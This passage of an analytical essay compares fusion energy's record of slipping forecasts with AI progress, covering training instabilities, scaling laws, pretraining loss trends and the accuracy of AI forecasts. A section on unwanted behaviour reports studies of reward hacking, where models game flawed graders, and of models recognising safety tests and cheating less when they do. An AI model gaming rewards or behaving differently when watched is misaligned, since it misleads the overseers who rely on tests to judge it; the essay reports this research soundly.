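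A better test may be under way, because private investors have greatly increased the supply of money. Paz-Soldan reproduces a chart in which cumulative funding rises from about $1 billion in 2020 to roughly $7 billion in 2024. SPARC has still slipped from 2025 to about 2027, the date that Wurzel and Hsu use, but it has not yet made a plasma, so plasma behavior cannot explain the delay. If SPARC comes close to its designers' published forecast of its gain within a few years of starting, the case for money as the main cause will be stronger. The case for hidden physics will be stronger if unexpected plasma behavior stalls a well-funded machine.

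### A rising triple product

The triple product rose enormously while the dates slipped. These figures come from Wurzel and Hsu, except for the doubling times, which follow from them:

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA | 9×10¹⁴ | |
| 1969 | T-3 | 2×10¹⁶ | 2.7 years |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2×10¹⁸ | 1 year |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2×10²⁰ | 1.5 years |
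| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9×10²⁰ | 4 years |
| 2039 | ITER, projected | 7.4×10²¹ | 14 years |

The figure for T-3 comes from a single set of discharges and is about 25 times lower than Artsimovich's numbers from the same year imply. With his numbers, the triple product doubled about every two and a half years between 1969 and 1976, which is still fast. Dean (2002) reports that fusion power rose a hundred-million-fold over 20 years, to more than 10 megawatts. Part of that rise came from switching to a deuterium-tritium mix, which fuses far more readily than deuterium alone.

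The table lists only records, so it omits setbacks such as Model C, whose triple product in 1969 was 10¹⁴, about a ninth of what ZETA had reached 12 years earlier. Growth in the triple product slowed for both of the disputed reasons. After 1984, more heating raised it only if the machine or its current was also larger, and after 1995 nobody built a larger tokamak for almost 30 years.

Measuring progress in powers of ten made the remaining work look smaller than it was. The triple product rose about 40,000-fold from T-3 to TFTR and has to rise only about ninefold more to reach ITER's projected value. But most of the earlier gains came from plasmas of a few cubic metres, and ITER's will have a volume of 830 cubic metres. If the trend from 1969 to 1984 had continued, the triple product would have reached ITER's value before 1992.

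The triple product also overstates how close the best machines came to breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu use the density and temperature at the centre of the plasma, where both are highest. TFTR holds the tokamak record because its ions reached 43 keV, well above the temperature at which a given triple product produces the most gain. JET achieved a higher gain in 1997 with a lower triple product.

In their earlier paper, Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain, cost and public acceptance as equally important for a power plant, and note that most private companies have chosen designs with lower triple products because they hope these will be cheaper or more acceptable to the public. A forecaster who watched only the triple product would miss delays in reducing cost or winning public acceptance. GAO (1979), the auditors who report to Congress, avoided that mistake. In September 1979, after the PLT result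 and with budgets still high, they warned that nobody knew when fusion would become commercially viable and that it should not be counted on for near- or mid-term energy needs.

Specialists now disagree about which remaining problem is hardest. Takeda told Gizmodo that the largest obstacle was now making all the systems of a plant work together, rather than plasma physics alone, while Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory in California named materials. Tammy Ma of Livermore expects progress to be proportional to funding.

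Holdren, who updated his Belfer Center notes in January 2026, thinks the problems beyond breakeven are not much easier than breakeven itself. He estimates that JET's best shot of 2023 could have yielded about 7 megawatts of electricity, while the machine drew about 500. The comparison is harsh because much of that power went to copper magnets, whereas a power plant would use superconducting ones. His objections about neutron damage and tritium do not depend on this comparison.

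Holdren is one of the more cautious forecasters, but his dates have slipped too. A committee he chaired wrote in 1989 that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later. He would now bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. The earliest plausible date has moved back by at least 20 years over a 37-year period, and the reasons he gives are mostly about engineering and cost.

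## Obstacles in AI that appear only at larger scale

Like tokamak designers, developers of AI models test their ideas on small systems and use the results to decide whether to pay for large ones. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

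Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text. After each batch, a program called the optimiser adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. The average error of the predictions, called the loss, should fall during training.

### Training runs that break down

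Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, describes about 20 sudden jumps in the training loss, which came at irregular intervals and did not occur in smaller versions of the model. The engineers took the text PaLM was processing when a jump began and trained an earlier copy of the model on it without trouble, so bad text alone could not explain the jumps. They never found a proper fix. After each jump, they restarted training from a copy saved about 100 steps before it and skipped a few hundred batches of text.

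Such spikes can occur when the learning rate is too high for the curvature of the loss. Near its minimum the loss is roughly a parabola, so with curvature λ and learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηλ). When η exceeds 2/λ, every step overshoots further than the last. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, summarise experiments in which training itself raises the curvature until it reaches the threshold of 2/η. The loss then spikes, and the parameters often settle in a flatter region where training can continue. The optimisers used for large models have a different threshold but behave similarly.

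Other failures build up slowly and do not recover. One of them starts in attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. The model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key, and scores the relevance of token j to token i as

z_ij = (q_i · k_j)/√d

where d is the length of the lists. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to exp(z_ij). If there are two tokens and their scores are 2 apart, the weights are 88 and 12 per cent.

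During training, the queries and keys can keep growing. Each score is a product of the two, so doubling both quadruples the scores and widens the gap from 2 to 8. The weights are then 99.97 and 0.03 per cent, so the model takes nearly all its information from one token. Training can hardly correct this, because the effect of a small change in the scores on the weights is proportional to w(1 − w), where w is the larger weight, and w(1 − w) has fallen from about 0.1 to 0.0003. If the scores keep growing, the loss rises and the run fails.

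Google researchers encountered this failure in an image model with 22 billion parameters, which they described in 2023. They addressed it by rescaling every query and key to a standard length, √d, before multiplying them. The score then cannot exceed √d, which is 8 if d is 64, apart from a scale factor that the model learns.

Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate. They trained transformers with between a few million and 4.8 billion parameters at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without the rescaling, the highest learning rate that a model could tolerate fell as the model grew, so large models failed even at ordinary learning rates. The rescaling prevented the failure in both small and large models, and a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully with it at 0.3.

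They also predicted a training failure. Every run whose largest attention score passed about 10,000 had broken down. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve showing how the largest score grew with model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted a score above 10,000 for the next model, which had 4.8 billion parameters. They trained it, and it failed, with a largest score close to the predicted value. They then imposed scores of various sizes on a network with 10 million parameters. Its loss got worse at scores of about 1,000, and at 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention.

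The same method revealed a little-documented problem. The optimiser divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients (which give the direction to move each parameter) plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Gradients shrink as models grow, and once they are as small as the constant, the steps are half the intended size. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

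These tests covered models less than a hundredth of PaLM's size, and larger models stayed more sensitive to the learning rate even with the remedy. Other changes can also bring the problem back. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot switched to a new optimiser for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, and attention scores in a medium-sized trial soon passed 1,000. Its engineers shrank the query and key parameters whenever a score rose above a set limit, and the full run on 15.5 trillion tokens had no loss spikes. Nobody seems to have predicted the attention failure, but finding a remedy took months at most.

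Hardware faults were much easier to predict. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models counts 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or one every three hours, and attributes 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips work in step, so one failure can stop them all. The rate was about one hardware fault per 65,000 hours of chip running time. At that rate, a laboratory with a single eight-chip server would have about one fault a year, and 100,000 chips would have one every 40 minutes.

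Meta's engineers saved copies of the model regularly and automated most restarts, which kept the run productive more than 90 per cent of the time. A chip that returns a wrong answer without reporting an error is harder to handle. Google expected such errors to affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two, according to its 2023 report. Its engineers looked for the faulty chips by repeating calculations exactly and scanning idle machines.

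### Smaller returns from bigger runs

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, found that the loss falls smoothly as models grow. With C for compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, their formula is roughly

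loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Such formulas, called scaling laws, resemble the confinement scalings of fusion and share some of their weaknesses. The 2020 paper advised developers to increase a model's size as the 0.73 power of compute. Two years later Google's DeepMind laboratory found that the exponent should be about 0.5, with the rest of the compute used to train on more text. When compute grows 1,000-fold, the older rule gives a model about five times too large.

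In November 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, saying that the gains from bigger pretraining runs had levelled off. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wrote that the approach "may be hitting a wall" and warned that governments were writing AI laws that assumed it would continue.

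Developers already had another way to improve models. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in writing before it answers. After pretraining, developers train such models by reinforcement learning, giving them problems whose answers a computer can check and strengthening whatever led to the right ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

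The index comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that people were saying at the time that pretraining had hit a wall. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures. The fourth, which did not speed up, gives models only five attempts at a program and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

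By August 2025 developers had trained several models with far more compute than GPT-4. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw no very large jumps from them. He estimated that the length of programming task that models could complete was doubling every 135 days, which was faster than the 185 days in 2024 but not dramatically so.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its own figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Two days later METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, published an analysis. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data:

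| Period | Fall in loss per year | Rise per year in the typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | 2% |
| After February 2026 | 0.156 | 17% |

The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. According to these lines, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the whole period before that.

The data also support the pessimists of 2024, at least for OpenAI. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Gains resumed with GPT-5.3. The older points may be less reliable because GPT-4 and GPT-4o divide text into tokens differently. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

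More compute is unlikely to explain the whole break. Under the 2020 formula, for the loss to fall seven times as fast, the yearly growth factor of compute would have to be raised to the seventh power, turning a threefold yearly increase into a 2,000-fold one. Better data or methods can substitute for compute, and because the test sample is code, adding more code to the training text might also lower the loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate these causes.

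In *gw's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation of the break. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute within a few months. The break would then be a one-off catch-up. This explanation fits the dates well, though gw does not claim to be certain of it.

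Capability indices did not show the same break. One reason, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan is now chief scientist of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. METR researchers hypothesize that differences in how well models use a longer written answer are another reason, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

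Industry-wide indices can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* found that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025. This might be the same benefit from reinforcement learning arriving later, rather than, as many people assumed, AI tools speeding up research.

Small experiments can miss improvements as well as problems. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and text from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs only 3.7 times. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth as many as large commercial runs use. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains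 that many new methods help little or even do harm at small scale and become useful only in large runs. Patel and Han may therefore have underestimated the benefit of better designs.

The scaling laws had predicted that each improvement in loss would take more compute than the last, but they could not be used to predict how useful a model with a given loss would be. The first remedy, reinforcement learning, reached the public two months before the reports of a slowdown. Pretraining improved again about 15 months after those reports.

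### Unwanted behaviour in more capable models

Reinforcement learning rewards a measured result, and a model can sometimes raise its score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. Researchers call this reward hacking. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues listed it among the main problems of AI safety and expected it to become more common as AI systems grew more complex. In 2022 Alexander Pan and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments with flawed rewards. More capable systems often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real task, and in some cases performance on the real task dropped abruptly at a certain level of capability.

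Results from language models are more mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one training environment, only models above a certain size gamed the reward. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families did so at similar rates, between 45 and 50 per cent.

The effect of a model's size is hard to separate from the effect of its training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares two versions of one large Chinese model, both with the same number of parameters. The version without extra reinforcement learning exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases, and the version with it did so in 13.9 per cent. The survey draws no general conclusion about the effect of size, because the published rates come from different tasks, prompts and tools.

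In some tests the trend runs the other way. *SpecBench* (2026) gives programming agents a set of visible tests and then checks their work against hidden ones. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though even the best model had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time, but a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models.

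Developers often train a separate "reward model" to score an AI's answers, and larger reward models are not reliably better at this. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They scored the honest answer above the gamed one in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs, and in most categories the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones.

A model may recognise a safety test and behave differently in it, which would make the test unreliable. Researchers measure this recognition by looking for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The pattern's score is how often it picks out the test prompt from a random pair of one test and one ordinary prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) applied this method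 to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It reported that recognition, measured this way, grew with model size as a power law, and proposed using the law to forecast larger models. The researchers left out the Qwen family, which did not fit the law, because they suspected that its training data had included test material.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more model sizes in each family, including Qwen. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt was a test.

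| Family | Parameters (billions) | Score of the internal signal | Correct answers when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| | 14 | 0.75 | 62% |
| | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |

In Qwen the signal rises and falls as the models get larger, while in Gemma 2 it falls steadily. Two checks found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test. The 2025 power law probably came from fitting one curve to several model families, most of which had only one or two sizes. Manek's largest model had 32 billion parameters, so his results do not rule out a growing signal in much larger models.

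The cues models use to recognise tests may change more regularly with scale than their accuracy does. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that small models relied on the prompt's format, while larger ones often reasoned about its content. Recent commercial models do seem to be getting better at recognising tests. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in METR's *Notes*, used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because a situation looked fake or a temptation looked planted.

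Recognising tests can also distort measurements of reward hacking. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two successive Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, and then added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
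| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, the newer model still exploited the flaw. The experiments took a few days, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that the newer model does better on such tests partly because it recognises them as tests.

People anticipated both problems years in advance. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that behaves well only while its makers are watching. Neither problem has a full remedy yet. Singh and Chaudhary cleaned the prompts and suppressed the internal signal, which changed the behaviour of small models in about 71 per cent of cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a broader approach that supplements the fixed tests with monitoring of training and real use, and with deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

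### Whether sudden jumps are real

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above some size did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models. The next year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied that most of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p and that an answer of ten tokens counts only if all of them are right. The score is then p¹⁰, if errors are independent:

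| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As models grow, their scores can rise smoothly when answers earn partial credit, but stay near zero and then shoot up when scoring is all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities on a large public benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, the improvement looked gradual.

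They were right about many of the published jumps, but this only partly helps a forecaster. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. The forecaster must also know in advance which smoothly changing quantity to track and how far it must rise before behaviour changes. In the attention failure, the attention scores grew smoothly with size, but the runs failed suddenly. Wortsman and colleagues could predict the next failure only because earlier ones had shown them that the danger level was 10,000.

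Loss, the smooth quantity that developers track most closely, has no such level. When OpenAI published its chart, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Reward hacking may be easier to anticipate. In the experiment that found a size threshold, researchers also questioned the models to see how well they understood the grader's weaknesses. Only models that showed measurable understanding visibly gamed the grader, so such questions might reveal the risk before a model acts on it.

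## Does the fusion record bear on AI forecasts?

Writers have compared AI with fusion mostly to argue that powerful AI is further away than its developers think. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, an undated LessWrong post from a time when the largest AI projects cost tens of millions of dollars, makes the simplest version of this argument. Its case is that physicists fully understand the laws that govern fusion and agree on a blueprint, and governments have committed tens of billions of dollars to building it, while AGI had no agreed theory or blueprint and much less money. It concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably further off. It gives fusion less than an even chance of producing net energy by 2035.

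One commenter replied that fusion researchers had repeatedly found the work harder than they expected and AI researchers had found it easier, so AI should come first. Another disagreed, saying that people had predicted thinking machines since Charles Babbage's time and had nearly always been too optimistic. A third objected to the money comparison, arguing that ITER's cost covers many years of construction and should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on chips over a similar period.

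The post's weakest premise is that a technology is closer when the laws behind it are known. In 1961 physicists knew all the laws that govern a plasma and still could not calculate how fast it would leak from Model C. The premise about money is also out of date. Heninger (2025), in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, estimates that building something impressive costs around a billion dollars in either field.

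Jeffrey Heninger worked in fusion before he turned to AI policy. His earlier AI Impacts piece, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI*, compares the two companies at about the end of 2023. OpenAI had 770 employees, and Commonwealth had more than 600 plus at least 100 contractors. OpenAI had raised five times as much money, but it was two to three years older, and at Commonwealth's age it had raised less. Heninger took this as some evidence that investors did not value the two technologies very differently.

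The two companies have since diverged. When Heninger wrote, SPARC was on schedule to start running in 2025. Becker (2025), in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*, gave the date as 2026, and the machine has still not run. By July 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year.

Other writers simply apply the joke about fusion to AI. Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to stay five to ten years off, and *how do you build the everything machine?* (World of Weird Things, 2025) applies a 20-year version to Silicon Valley's ambitions. *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* (2025) presents both histories as early hopes dashed by experiments. Its author had to revise the piece after a physicist pointed out that fusion researchers had made progress with some of the instabilities it described.

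The joke once fitted AI fairly well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a study of 95 predictions made before 2015, which tended to put AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when people made them. Since then the dates have moved closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in a large survey of experts was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. If the joke still held, the date would have been one year later. Prediction markets now centre on the 2030s. But earlier dates are not necessarily more accurate. Richard Post brought his fusion date forward after the T-3 results, and he was wrong.

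### Delay and safety

All these writers use fusion to warn of an obstacle that will delay powerful AI and that today's models are too weak to reveal. The same history can support a worry about safety even if AI arrives on time, because developers test their methods for controlling AI on the models they have, and those methods might fail on a much more capable one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is the best-known statement of this argument. He reasons that a highly capable system has options a weaker one lacks, so some dangerous behaviour will not appear at safe levels of ability, or will return after developers think they have removed it. Nobody can test a fix for a lethal failure by letting the failure happen. He sets a very low bar for success and would accept a system that did one great engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary,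 *On AGI Ruin*, reduces the core of the argument to having no second chance and little time.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* shows how this could happen even if the technical problem were fairly easy. A developer finds and fixes everything wrong with a model that is not quite able to kill everyone, then scales it up. The old methods fail on the new model for reasons that a little tinkering would fix, but the model kills everyone before the developer can try.

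ITER's engineers have a mild version of this problem, because their software for predicting disruptions needs examples of them, and the machine can withstand only a few. They deal with this by raising the current in stages, which they can do because they could build another tokamak if this one failed. Physicists were able to try again after every bad surprise in fusion, and they took between two and twenty years to find remedies. That record is not reassuring if Yudkowsky is right that AI would allow no second chance.

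Combining safety methods would help only if they failed for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that every known method fails under some conditions, so the value of using many depends on how much those conditions overlap. Suppose three methods each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that a jump in capability defeats all of them at once, the chance that all three fail is 5.1 per cent, and a fourth such method lowers it only to 5.0.

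The main reply rests on an assumption by DeepMind's researchers that AI's abilities will not leap far ahead without a comparable leap in computing power or research effort. If so, developers could find each new failure while it was still harmless, in a model only slightly stronger than the last. AI's history partly supports this, since researchers saw reward hacking and the recognition of tests in weak models years before either could do much damage. But test recognition undermines this way of finding failures. A model may cheat less when it recognises a test, whereas a plasma leaks just as much when a physicist is measuring it.

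The philosopher Marcus Arvan made a more sweeping claim in Scientific American in 2025, calling alignment a "fool's errand" because a large model can behave in far more ways than anyone could check. The same reasoning would imply that physicists can't predict how a plasma with 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre will behave, since nobody could check all its states. Yet formulas fitted to a few tokamaks predict others of similar size quite well. Those formulas fail when physicists apply them to new conditions, which is closer to Yudkowsky's worry than to Arvan's.

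The case for expecting delays in AI is separate from the case for concern about its safety. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, and say that companies are not on track to align it. They are more worried about safety because they expect no long delay.

### How alike the two fields are

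Fusion and AI differ most in how long each step takes. A high-temperature superconductor that appeared in 2018 allows magnetic fields twice as strong as ITER's. Heninger calculates that this cuts a reactor's volume eightfold, which made fusion affordable for private investors. Even so, Commonwealth Fusion Systems has spent eight years on its first machine. OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss shows 13 models in about four years, or roughly one every four months. An AI developer can try a fix for a problem and test it on a new model in less time than a fusion company needs to build a set of magnets.

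Small systems are an imperfect guide in both fields. Google's researchers could reproduce the attention failure in small models once they knew what to look for, but no existing tokamak can match ITER's ratio of gyroradius to plasma size. Heninger writes that existing tokamaks will never make a working power plant and that nobody has tested one at the necessary scale, but that fusion companies stay with the tokamak because what physicists learned on small ones transfers better to a large one than to a new design. AI developers have made much the same choice in staying with the transformer.

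Fusion also has a sharp threshold, below which a plant has no electricity to sell. Suppose that a plant turns heat into electricity at 40 per cent efficiency and that its heating systems deliver to the plasma half the electricity they use. For each megawatt of heating, the plant must supply two megawatts of electricity, and it gets back 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts. It breaks even at a Q of 4, not counting the electricity its magnets and pumps use. At the gain of JET's last campaign, about a third, a plant would recover about a quarter of the electricity it used for heating.

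An AI model that does a third of a job can still be worth paying for. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks. One commenter on Heninger's post said that fusion had not yet had its "GPT-3 moment", when outsiders saw that the technology worked. AGI may still have a threshold, because a company that wants to dismiss its human researchers needs AI that can do nearly all of their work, and 90 per cent would not be enough.

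AI becomes useful gradually, so it earns money while it is still being developed. Fusion has depended on governments, whose support rose and fell with the price of oil. An AI company with paying customers can keep working on an obstacle that would have ended a fusion project. Its income could also fall if customers stopped seeing improvement.

Theory is weak in both fields. Fusion has the better equations, although they took decades to become useful for forecasting. AI researchers can predict a model's loss over a wide range of sizes, but not which abilities the model will have.

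AI helps to build its successors, whereas a fusion plant's electricity, as the same commenter noted, does not make the next plant easier to design. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This feedback might help AI developers overcome obstacles faster than people could alone.

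Automating AI research would take the forecasts into conditions that nobody has measured. The confinement formulas of the 1970s failed after a similar change, when beams became the main source of heating. Most measurements of AI progress come from years when people did nearly all the research. A formula fitted to those years could prove too pessimistic if AI systems doing research speed up one another's work, or too optimistic if they have to wait for the same chips.

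Fusion researchers have also been more open than AI companies. Artsimovich let a British team bring its own laser to T-3, and Heninger reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems sells its superconducting tape to competitors. He attributes this openness to a culture that fusion researchers chose, since he thinks the two industries have similar incentives. AI companies keep their main techniques secret, so outsiders learn about obstacles late. For example, OpenAI published the figures that show its pretraining stall only after improvement had resumed.

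### The record of AI forecasts

Fusion forecasters have been too optimistic for most of 70 years. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found the opposite error. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

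| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd, August 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of programming task completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
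| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts had been more bullish than most. He traces his errors partly to early 2025, when nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would continue. He often forecast something between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued.

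AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic. Todd reckons that allowing six to 18 months for what they promised in the next six would have worked well, which stretches their dates by a factor of one to three. Homi Bhabha's 20-year forecast for fusion has already stretched by a factor of more than 3.5, and nobody knows the final figure. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems said SPARC would take four years, and it now seems to need about six, a factor of 1.5. On that short record, a private fusion company's delays look more like those of AI companies than those of the old fusion programme.

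Many people thought *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was extreme. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

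The group's dates have shifted. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave only even odds that AI would reach a harder milestone, replacing the best human researchers, before 2029. By November all the update's authors thought this likely to happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

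METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. They have not settled why the model failed. This surprise resembles the T-3 result, because it pointed to faster progress and theory had nearly ruled it out. It is also a reason to distrust the replacement forecast, which relies on one uncertain measurement and on trends extended well beyond it.

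Todd's scores cover only a year and a half, and most are for tests whose answers a computer can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between such tests and open-ended work. When they had AI agents do their own research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think institutions will determine how soon it has effects. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials will still take years.

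The evidence on effects favours them so far. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and they were right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small anonymous tracker, had settled five predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed. Two of the misses were predictions that AI would replace radiologists and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The tracker picks the most prominent claims, so its score is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but both of these misses concern what people would do with the technology.

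Benchmark scores could mislead a forecaster as the triple product did in fusion. One reason to worry less is that customers already pay for AI's intermediate results.

### What a forecaster should change

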